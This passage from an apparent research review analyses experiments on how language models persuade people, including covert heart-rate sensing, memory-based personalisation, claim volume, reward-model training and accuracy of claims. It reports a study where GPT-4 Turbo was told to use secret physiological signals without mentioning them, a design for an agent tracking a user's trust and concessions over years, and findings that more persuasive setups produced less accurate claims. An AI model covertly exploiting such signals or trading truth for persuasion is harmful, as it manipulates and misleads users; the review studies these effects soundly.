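A model could also adapt to signals that people don't know they are giving. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of them, the model received measures of how much these signals had varied during the person's last turn. The researchers instructed it to work out the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

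While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Over all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side when it had the signals (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved towards its side in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

A shift of 0.57 is 9.5% of the distance from 1 to 7, which would be far larger than the 0.43 pp in the UK study. But the confidence interval runs from 1% to 18% of the scale, and when studies this small find an effect, their estimates tend to be large.

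The design also leaves the cause uncertain. When Wei and colleagues switched the sensing off, they removed the instructions to judge the person's state as well as the data. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both, and in 15% when it had only the instructions. The data therefore changed what the model wrote, but this doesn't show that it read anyone's emotions correctly. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, with a question mark in 68% of its replies compared with 92% without them. Perhaps plain statements are more persuasive than questions, and any stream of numbers would have had the same result. Giving the model another participant's heart rate would be a simple way to test this.

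### A model that remembers

All of these experiments gave the model only information from a form or signals collected over a few minutes. Commercial assistants can have much more. *PersistBench* (2026) describes how they extract facts about the user from past conversations, store them and insert them into the instructions for new conversations. Many insert all the stored facts each time. A user who asks about a tax proposal might therefore get an answer from a model that has notes on their debts, divorce and opinion of the last government.

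This could matter more than the UK figure suggests, because most of these things would never come up in a nine-minute chat about tax. A persuader could also learn from its failures. *MERIT* (2026) describes a design for an agent that talks to the same user over several years. The agent keeps records of past sessions, the user's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked, and how the user makes concessions.

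*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment with people, though it did not measure persuasion. In it, 992 people talked to a model about their relationships every day for five days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a summary of a long questionnaire, and the third's received no information about them.

On the first day, people with either personalised model were less inclined to take its advice than those in the third group. The model with memory had no stored information about them yet, so the likely cause is the instructions to personalise, which both models shared. By the end, people who had used the model with memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones, in a separate task about unusual uses for a household object. The result for plausible suggestions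 came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. People also began to reveal personal details faster to the model with memory, which would give a persuader more information to use.

In all three groups, people felt closer to the model and found it more useful as the days went by, and personalisation made no detectable difference to either. An experiment on memory and persuasion would therefore need a group that talks just as often to a model without memory. Otherwise researchers could easily mistake the effect of familiarity for the effect of memory.

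## Information volume: why conversations packed with claims persuade more

In the UK study, giving a model personal information about its audience raised its persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points. Telling it to focus on facts raised the effect by 2.29 points, more than five times as much.

Hackenburg and colleagues obtained the second figure by randomly giving the model one of eight prompts in each persuasive conversation. A plain prompt told it to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each described one strategy, and the "mega" prompt described all six and let the model use any or none of them.

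| Prompt | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the plain prompt (pp) | Claims per conversation, second study | Claims per conversation, third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present plenty of facts and evidence | +2.29 | 9.1 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Choose freely among the six strategies | +1.37 | 6.5 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetorical techniques from debates in Parliament | +1.26 | 6.6 | 12.8 |
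| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 6.1 | 12.0 |
| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the proposal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The study's abstract reports that the information prompt was 27% more persuasive than the plain one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.84 to 2.75 percentage points. The models also largely followed their instructions. When GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations for signs of each strategy, the assigned strategy usually dominated.

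The results from the mega prompt suggest that the models were bad at choosing how to persuade people. That prompt let them rely entirely on facts, but they made far fewer claims than under the information prompt and persuaded people less.

Deep canvassing, which campaigners developed for doorstep conversations, performed poorly. The motivational interview in the American study by Argyle and colleagues also relied on asking questions, and it was often the weakest treatment there. A model that spends its first few turns asking about someone's views has fewer left to make a case. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people may find an AI less empathetic than a human, so listening and storytelling could still work well for a human canvasser.

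### What an extra claim was worth

The researchers then asked whether the number of claims explained these differences. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

That check was fairly easy to pass. The average AI message contained only 0.7 claims, but the researchers chose test messages spread evenly from no claims to ten, and two counters will agree more easily on messages that differ so much. All 198 test messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which made far fewer claims than the newer models. And a correlation would not reveal consistent overcounting. The ranking of the prompts is probably correct, because the information prompt led by a wide margin, but how much a single claim adds to persuasion is less certain.

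To estimate that value, the researchers averaged the number of claims and the final opinions under each prompt in four sets of conversations, two from the first study and one from each of the others. This gave 32 pairs of averages. They then fitted a line to each set, with the same slope for all four. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38), so a prompt that produced ten more claims than another would typically be 3 percentage points more persuasive.

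The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.99. Hackenburg and colleagues gave nearly the same figures in their preprint, 0.76 with an interval of 0.05 to 0.99. The data are compatible with anything from a very weak relationship to an almost perfect one.

Several results don't fit the idea that each claim adds a fixed amount of persuasion. In the second study, the information prompt produced 5.7 more claims than the plain prompt and was 2.05 percentage points (pp) more persuasive. In the third study, it produced 17.5 more claims, which should have added 5.2 pp at 0.30 pp per claim, but it added only 2.81 pp.

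The norms prompt is a bigger problem for the idea that more claims persuade more. In the third study, it produced nearly three times as many claims as the plain prompt but was 0.91 pp less persuasive. Many of these claims were probably about how many people supported the proposal, and a poll result can be easy to check without giving people much reason to agree. Deep canvassing also fits the idea badly. In the same study, it produced only two fewer claims than the plain prompt but was 3.47 pp less persuasive, so something besides the number of claims must explain the difference.

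The persuasive value of a claim also varied between models. The next table uses data from the third study. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the other seven prompts combined and the second is for the information prompt. The last column shows how much participants agreed, after the conversation, with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot".

| Model | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (pp) | Gain per extra claim (pp) | Felt they had learned a lot (0–100) |
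|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 0.23 | 65.6 → 72.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 0.36 | 67.4 → 78.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 0.19 | 70.8 → 80.3 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 0.13 | 66.0 → 74.8 |

Grok-3 made the most claims but was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o. People also felt they had learned less from its 35 claims than from GPT-4.5's 22. In this table, how much people felt they had learned is more closely related to persuasion than the number of claims is. The same was true across the eight prompts, where feeling informed had a correlation of 0.90 with persuasion.

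Perhaps people respond to information that is new or useful to them, and a thirtieth statistic on the same point adds little. But the rating also has a weakness, because people who have changed their minds may conclude that they must have learned a lot.

Claims also seem to explain differences in persuasiveness between versions of the AI better than they explain why conversations persuade at all. The average persuasive conversation contained 5.6 claims and had an effect of 9.4 percentage points (pp), but at 0.30 pp per claim, the claims would account for only 1.7 pp. Deep canvassing, with between one and three claims per conversation, still had an effect of nearly 7 pp.

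### How much of the variation claims explain

The conversations differed in their prompts, models, model training and personalisation. To include all of these in the analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues used a two-stage regression. This method first predicts the suspected cause from the conditions the researchers assigned, then tests how well those predictions explain the outcome.

In the first stage, a machine-learning program predicted the number of claims in a conversation from its conditions alone: the study, the model, any extra training, the prompt and whether the AI had personal information. For example, it might predict 28 claims for the newer GPT-4o with the information prompt, regardless of the participant.

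In the second stage, the researchers used these predictions to explain people's final opinions, adjusting for their initial opinion and the study they were in. The predictions depend only on the conditions, so unlike actual claim counts, they don't vary with how curious or bored a participant was.

The researchers compared the result with those of two other regressions, one that left out the predicted claims and one that added direct predictions of how far each condition would move opinions. The latter captured about as much of the difference between conditions as any analysis could. Including predicted claims closed 44% of the gap between the two, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training (the stage after initial training that shapes how a model behaves).

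These percentages describe variation between conditions. They don't mean that claims explain 44% of why one person changes their mind and another does not.

They also don't prove that the claims were the cause. That would require the conditions to affect persuasion only by changing the number of claims, which is hard to believe. The newer GPT-4o may also choose better examples than the older one, or explain things more clearly. Even if clearer explanations did all the persuading, the newer model would still make more claims and persuade more people, so the regression would show an effect of claims that didn't exist. The information prompt has the same problem, because it asked for a logical case and named experts as well as facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later slowed and shortened the AI's replies, which is a more direct test of volume.

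### Reward models and larger models

The UK researchers also tried to train models to be more persuasive. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of their conversations to predict, at any point in a conversation, how persuasive it would turn out to be. At every turn, this reward model picked the best of at least 12 replies that another LLM had written.

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried the reward model with two of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and modify. It raised their persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points (pp), from 7.3 pp, and their claim count by 1.15 per conversation. The researchers treat this as further evidence that information drives persuasion. But if each extra claim adds 0.30 pp, 1.15 more claims would add only about 0.35 pp, or 15% of the gain. The reward model was probably selecting mainly for something else, such as better arguments, more relevant facts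 or a better tone.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, fine-tuning the same Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added 0.42 claims per conversation but had no detectable effect on persuasion (+0.26 pp). Some of those conversations may have gone well because the participant was easy to persuade, and a model can't reproduce that by imitating the conversation.

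The reward model most helped the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an LLM) and can run on a laptop. The Llama model's persuasive effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 pp, the 51% increase reported in the study's abstract. That was slightly more than the 8.55 pp that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved without a reward model. However, achieving this result took more than a laptop, because the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o.

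Commercial models gained much less from the reward model, with an increase of 0.80 percentage points in the third study and no detectable gain in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would mean smaller differences for the reward model to select on.

Larger models, as measured by the computation used in their initial training, were also more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.59 pp more persuasion across all the models, and 1.83 pp across the open models, which the researchers had all post-trained in the same way. In the first study, the effect ranged from 1.24 pp for the smallest open model, with half a billion parameters, to 8.70 pp for the largest, with 405 billion.

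Among commercial models, size had no clear relationship with persuasion. Each tenfold increase in size was associated with an estimated increase in persuasion of 0.32 percentage points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Developers had post-trained these models in different and undisclosed ways, which could easily hide an effect of size.

The two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. The March 2025 version was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though they were probably the same size (OpenAI has not published their sizes). According to the fitted line, training a model with a hundred times as much computation would add only 3.19 points.

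The number of claims may explain more of this gain than of the reward model's. Leaving aside the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made about 6.5 more claims per conversation than the older one and was 3.3 pp more persuasive. At the average gain per claim, the extra claims would account for 1.9 pp of that difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if someone combined the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. They selected the 500 conversations whose conditions were expected to be most persuasive. The average effect in these was 15.9 percentage points, and the AI made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, about four times the average across all conversations.

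### Taking the facts away

Researchers can also test the role of facts by stopping the model from using them. The first experiment in *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, did this for conspiracy theories. It divided 1,297 people among eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4.

Most of the changes made little difference. The conversation still reduced belief when:

- the researchers told people openly that the AI aimed to change their minds
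- they asked people to debate the AI
- the AI gave factual information without otherwise trying to persuade
- the AI kept its answers short

The conversations failed only when the AI tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence, a version for which Costello and colleagues report a null effect. They still worked when the AI presented facts without trying to persuade. However, the experiment was too small to rule out moderate differences among the versions that worked.

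Two other findings support this explanation, though less strongly. Of the AI's tactics, only those that used reasoning helped to account for the change in belief. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. People can be wrong about why they changed their minds, but here their accounts agree with the experiment.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea in elections. The AI supported one of two leading candidates over three rounds of conversation. Participants rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

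These election experiments compared people whose AI supported one candidate with people whose AI supported the other, with no neutral control group. Each result is therefore the gap between two groups that the AIs were trying to persuade in opposite directions, and is not directly comparable with the persuasive effects in the UK study. In Canada and Poland, each AI moved its own group by about 5 points, roughly half of the gap.

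| Election | Participants | Gap with the ordinary AI (points) | Gap when the AI avoided facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canadian federal, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Polish presidential, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

When the AI avoided facts, the gap shrank by 5.9 points in Canada (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9.3) and by 7.7 in Poland (3.7 to 11.8). It shrank by only 1.6 points when the Polish AI did not personalise its answers, which could easily be chance.

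The Polish AI that supported Karol Nawrocki without facts even seemed to put off his own supporters, who moved 3.3 points towards his opponent. Lin and colleagues say the AI caused this, but the figure is a before-and-after change among people who already favoured Nawrocki, and some of them would probably have given a less extreme answer the second time anyway.

In Canada, the prompt for the AI without facts also removed more than facts. The ordinary AI's prompt told it to use compelling arguments, analogies and metaphors, address concerns and counter objections. The other prompt kept the analogies and metaphors but dropped the arguments and the answers to objections. Lin and colleagues found that in the conversations, the AI without facts also did less to make people think the issue through and less to answer objections in advance. The same was true in Poland. The experiments therefore show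 the value of a reasoned, factual case, but not how much of that value came from the facts.

The researchers had two LLMs score each conversation for 27 persuasion strategies, from storytelling to name-calling, to see which were associated with persuasion. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this study and the UK one, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of persuasion. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less common and less persuasive.

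This part of the evidence is correlational. Lin and colleagues left out one strategy, answering objections, because its use depends on how many objections a person raises, and people who object a lot are probably harder to persuade. The same problem could affect the findings about facts.

### Why facts might matter more in some conversations

Lin and colleagues found much smaller effects in the US election than in Canada or Poland. The effects were large again in Massachusetts, where an AI discussed a vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards voting yes, compared with a control group that discussed cats and dogs. The interval is wide, from 6.0 to 23.7, because there were only 99 strong opponents.

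Prior knowledge may explain part of this pattern. By late 2024, most Americans had heard a lot about Donald Trump and probably far less about the regulation of psychedelics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research on election campaigns finding that voters are easier to persuade with information about candidates they know less about. The American conversations were also more persuasive when they were about policy (a gap of roughly 3.8 points) than about the candidates' personalities (roughly 2.0 points). Policy offers more facts that a voter may not have heard, although the two kinds of conversation also differ in other ways.

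The subject may also explain why removing facts made the conversations in these experiments so much less persuasive, when UK conversations with hardly any claims still worked fairly well. Someone who believes that the moon landings were faked is wrong about a fact, and it is hard to correct them without evidence. But a model can argue for a policy without giving a statistic for a fact-checker to count, for example by saying that cheaper trains would help people who can't afford a car. The UK model could still make arguments like this when it made few claims, whereas the Canadian prompt discouraged arguments as well as facts.

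Even if persuasion requires some facts, it may not require many. In *Just the Facts*, the concise AI wrote about half as many words as the ordinary one, with no sign of a weaker effect. Once a model has answered the main reason for a belief, further evidence may add little. But people can have several separate concerns about a policy question, so a model that covers more of them may be more likely to address one that matters to a given person.

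A large number of claims could also persuade people who learn little from them. Few people can check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation, and some may assume that a case with so much support must be strong. If that were the main reason, Grok-3 should have been the most persuasive model, and it was not. But its claims were also the least accurate, and some participants may have noticed.

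## Testing information volume by slowing and shortening the AI's replies

The prompts that raised the number of claims in the UK study also changed how the AI argued, so it was unclear which change had persuaded people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt's strategy the same and limited how much and how quickly the AI could write. They did this after the AI had beaten every group of people they tested it against, including champion debaters, whose replies were less than a fifth as long.

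### AI against expert persuaders

The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. Three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age or returning the Parthenon Marbles, and the fourth measured charitable donations. In the opinion experiments, people typed to a partner for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether it was a human or an AI. The AI was one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and was given the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in the UK study. The control group again had a non-political chat.

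The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific workers to professionals. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals by vote and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best four persuaders in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

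| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead is based only on the second experiment, while the others are based on the AI's results from all three opinion experiments. In the first experiment alone, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points.

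The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also stop at any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more claims per conversation. But that was an increase from only about 3 claims to about 4.6, while the AI averaged 37. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

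The debaters could hardly have typed fast enough to match the AI's output. Before coaching, they took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, or 34 words a minute. The AI replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words.

The chat platform made this difference somewhat larger than it would be elsewhere. It blocked copying and pasting, to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for an answer. A campaigner pasting prepared paragraphs could send facts much faster, and so could anyone speaking, since people talk several times faster than these debaters typed.

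### Giving the AI human limits

The second experiment included a constrained AI alongside the ordinary one and the coached debaters. The researchers made the constrained AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply, with some random variation, and aimed for an average of 51 words per reply. Both targets came from the debaters' performance in the first experiment.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, using this formula:

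next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the target average length, p is the share of planned conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words in the first 40% of its conversations. To finish at 51, it must average (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words in the rest. This adjustment matches the average length over the whole experiment, but individual replies could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's. The final average was about 55 words.

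With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). In a direct comparison, the unconstrained AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the limited version (2.8 to 5.5). Because the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, the limits caused that difference.

The number of turns hardly changed, at 6.4 and 6.5, so people had about as many chances to raise an objection and get an answer from the constrained AI. Yet it lost about 30% of its persuasive effect. Interactivity alone is therefore a poor explanation for the AI's advantage over experts. It may still contribute, because a 55-word reply also answers an objection less fully than a 294-word one.

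Speed and length probably explain only part of the AI's advantage over ordinary people. The AI led random laypeople by 8.2 points, and limiting the speed and length of its replies reduced its effect by only 4.2. The constrained AI still had an effect of about 9.7 points, roughly twice that of the laypeople in the first experiment. Volume may explain some of the remaining difference, because the limits were based on debaters and laypeople may have written less. But the AI probably also chose better arguments than an ordinary person would.

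A slow AI might also be able to do better than tie with the debaters. The constrained AI kept a strategy of supplying many facts, which may be a poor choice with only 55 words. The debaters, by contrast, had many hours to work out what suited short messages.

### Claims or words?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the limits on the speed and length of the AI's replies worked by reducing how much information it gave. The constrained AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. They argued that if information was the reason, people should mainly notice a loss of information, and the number of claims should predict how persuasive both humans and AI are.

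After the conversation, people rated their partner on seven qualities. With the constrained AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while ratings of how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5. The researchers expected this pattern, but as in the UK study, such ratings may partly reflect how far people were persuaded. The drop in feeling understood suggests that the shorter replies also dealt less fully with what people had said.

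The researchers compared claim counts and average persuasive effects across 13 conditions, which covered different groups of humans and versions of the AI. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Because the researchers used a logarithmic scale for claims, each doubling corresponds to the same predicted gain in persuasion, whether from 5 to 10 or from 20 to 40.

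They then tested whether the AI still had an advantage over humans when both made the same number of claims, and found no clear advantage. Humans were an estimated 0.9 points less persuasive than the AI when the constrained AI was left out (interval from 3.0 less to 1.1 more), and an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive when it was included (interval from 0.1 less to 3.0 more).

This analysis is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison because nobody assigned the number of claims, and the groups that made more of them were also more skilled or better prepared. The claim counts also overlap little, with a debater making three claims and an AI making 37, so comparing the two at the same count requires assuming that the logarithmic curve is accurate between those numbers.

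The number of claims is also hard to separate from the number of words, because longer replies usually contain more claims. Comparing the debaters with the two versions of the AI helps a little. Small differences in the table mean little, because the debaters' claim counts are calculated from the size of their gain after coaching and the effects come from slightly different analyses.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (pp) |
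|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | about 3 | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | about 61 | about 4.6 | 9.7 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | about 37 | about 13.9 |

The constrained AI made over two and a half times as many claims as the coached debaters, in replies of similar length, but was no more persuasive. This is hard to explain if the number of claims drives persuasion. The unconstrained AI made about three times as many claims as the constrained one and was 4.2 points more persuasive. If persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, the constrained AI should have beaten the debaters by about 3.6 points, which is well outside the interval for the actual difference.

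The debaters may have made up for having fewer facts with better judgement about which to use. Or a claim may need some explanation before it persuades anyone. The constrained AI made a claim about every 30 words, compared with about every 50 for the unconstrained AI, so it had less room to explain why each claim mattered. If that explains the result, it would be fair to say the unconstrained AI had more information, but counting claims would be a poor way to measure it.

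### What 25 extra claims were worth

The unconstrained AI made about 25 more claims than the constrained one. At the 0.30 percentage points per claim that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in the UK study, its lead should have been:

25 × 0.30 = 7.5 percentage points

The actual difference was 4.2 points, or 0.17 per claim. Even if the earlier figure were 0.23 points per claim, the bottom of its 95% interval, the predicted difference would be 5.75 points, just above the top of the interval for the actual difference.

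Diminishing returns are a likely reason. A logarithmic curve through the results for the two versions of the AI rises by about 2.6 points each time the number of claims doubles. On that curve, one more claim adds about 0.31 points for an AI that makes 12 claims, which is almost exactly the earlier figure, and 0.10 points for an AI that makes 37. Two data points can't establish the shape of a curve, but the gain per claim also shrank in the UK study when the information prompt produced more claims.

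However, the two figures are not strictly comparable. The UK prompts differed in style as well as in claims, while the later experiment used the same strategy throughout. The later experiment also used newer models and covered only ten proposals, compared with 707 in the UK study, and debaters had chosen those ten because they expected to argue them well.

The earlier and later research may not define a "claim" in quite the same way. The earlier counts came from GPT-4o, while the later research used an automated system that extracted claims and then checked them by searching the web. One system might count "wind supplied 30% of Britain's electricity, up from 3% in 2010" as one claim, and another might count it as two. A system that splits sentences more finely finds more claims in the same text, so each claim appears less persuasive.

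### What else the limits changed

The experiment changed the length of replies, their speed and the number of claims together. The 4.2 points are therefore the combined effect of all three, and the effect of each cannot be separated with this design.

Reply speed might affect persuasion separately from length. Someone who objects to the constrained AI waits a minute and a half for its reply, which gives them time for counterarguing (producing objections to a persuasive message while receiving it). The unconstrained AI sends 294 words at once, and after reading them, the person may find their original objection less important than the five new points that need an answer. A long, fast reply could therefore persuade partly by giving people less opportunity to object. But a person who is waiting could just as well open another tab and stop thinking about the proposal, or get annoyed, as the lower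 enjoyment ratings might suggest.

Longer replies could be more persuasive even without adding facts. They have room to explain a claim, concede a point and answer two objections from someone's message instead of one. They also keep people reading about the proposal for longer. Over an average of 6.4 or 6.5 turns per conversation, the unconstrained AI wrote nearly 1,900 words and the constrained AI about 350.

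The brief AI in *Just the Facts* showed no loss of persuasiveness, but that experiment could easily have missed a loss of 4.2 points. The brief AI also wrote considerably more than the constrained one here (588 words per conversation), and it didn't make participants wait for replies.

Separating these influences would take at least three more versions of the AI: one that sends short replies immediately, one that sends long replies after a delay, and one that sends long replies immediately but includes only about 12 claims in them. If the last version were as persuasive as the unconstrained AI, the extra claims did not make the unconstrained AI more persuasive. Writing instructions for that version would be difficult, because an AI that has to fill 294 words with hardly any facts may become vague.

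### Why quantity might persuade

Suppose that more claims do make a conversation more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three explanations.

Each claim may add a little to the case. A person who learns that a policy is cheap, popular and successful in Denmark has three reasons to support it instead of one. If the claims were equally good and independent, persuasion would rise in proportion to their number. Later claims would add less if the AI used its best points first or began to repeat itself, as it probably would by the thirtieth claim.

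More claims also raise the chance that one of them fits the person. In this case, most claims do nothing, but someone who cares only about hospital waiting times may be won over by the single sentence about hospitals. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each claim has a 5% chance of being the right one. The chance that a conversation contains at least one is then:

- with 12 claims: 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%
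- with 37 claims: 1 − 0.95³⁷ = 85%
- with 62 claims: 1 − 0.95⁶² = 96%

The first 25 extra claims raise the chance by 39 percentage points and the next 25 by only 11, so this explanation predicts diminishing returns even if later claims are as good as earlier ones. It would also help explain why personal information added so little in the UK study. Knowing in advance what a person cares about is much more useful to a debater with room for four or five claims than to an AI that can cover nearly everything the person might care about.

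Or people may treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. This common shortcut is reasonable when the other side is honest and had to work to find its evidence. But an AI can produce 37 claims for nearly any position in a few seconds, so the number of claims is much weaker evidence that the position is right.

The ratings are consistent with both explanations. People felt they had learned less from the constrained AI, as they would if individual facts mattered, but they might also have felt this if they were merely impressed by the number of statistics. The AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among the better informed). This also fits both explanations, because people who know little are more likely to find the facts new, but they are also less able to judge them and so have more reason to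 rely on how many there are.

A better test would vary the relevance of claims independently of their number. If people respond to the number of claims regardless of quality, 30 weak claims should persuade them nearly as well as 30 good ones. Persuasion may instead depend on reaching one claim that matters to the person, in which case a few claims chosen for that person should work nearly as well as 30 generic ones.

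### Sounding certain

An AI may also out-persuade people because it sounds more confident. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence for this in an online quiz. Each of the ten questions had two possible answers, and quiz takers earned money for correct ones. While they decided, a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, which the researchers had picked at random. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding.

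Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders.

Liu and colleagues tried to explain the difference by counting several kinds of words, including hedges such as "maybe" and "maximisers", which mark the top end of a scale, such as "completely", "absolutely" and "definitely". Claude used maximisers more densely than the humans did, and persuaders who used more of them won more agreement. When the researchers analysed five features together, including word count, only maximisers accounted for a clear part of Claude's advantage. The word count result seems to be evidence against information volume.

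The estimates support that reading much less. Of Claude's total advantage of 7.9 points in this analysis, maximisers accounted for an estimated 1.4 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7) and word count for 4.8 (−1.4 to 10.9). The estimate for word count was more than three times as large, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This imprecision is to be expected, because nearly all the long messages came from Claude and nearly all the short ones from humans, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from everything else about Claude.

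The result for maximisers is also correlational. Liu and colleagues warn that they counted words without regard to context, and that maximisers may be a proxy for some other feature of the AI's writing. Their second experiment is another reason for caution, because DeepSeek v3 used maximisers more often than Claude but had no clear overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first experiment.

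Confidence may also become less persuasive with repeated exposure. Claude's lead over humans was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less willing to follow Claude afterwards, but the same experience with a human persuader had no detectable effect.

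Conviction could still matter more in a quiz than in a conversation about the pension age. Few people have a stake in the answer to a trivia question, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a partner who seems certain. But conviction doesn't easily explain why the constrained AI lost 4.2 points. A 55-word reply can sound just as certain as a 294-word one, and shortening a reply often removes the qualifications first. Conviction more plausibly explains why even the constrained AI did so much better than ordinary people.

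## Whether the claims have to be true

If the number of claims is what persuades people, invented claims might work as well as true ones, and a model can generate any number of them.

### How accurate the models were

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score the accuracy of each claim from the UK study, from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. They counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. By that generous standard, 81% of the claims were accurate. The average score was 77.

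GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, on the same fairly easy set of test messages as the claim counts.

Accuracy fell when the researchers told the best persuaders to concentrate on facts:

| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
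| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

The two rows for GPT-4.5 differ by 12 to 16 points, although both studies used the same set of proposals. This difference is about as large as the effect of the prompt, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

Other changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but had no detectable effect on persuasion.

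It would be easy to conclude that the errors were doing the persuading. But the information prompt added true claims too. The March 2025 GPT-4o made 27.8 claims per conversation with that prompt and 9.4 with the others, so the approximate numbers are:

- true claims: 27.8 × 0.62 = 17.2, up from 9.4 × 0.78 = 7.3
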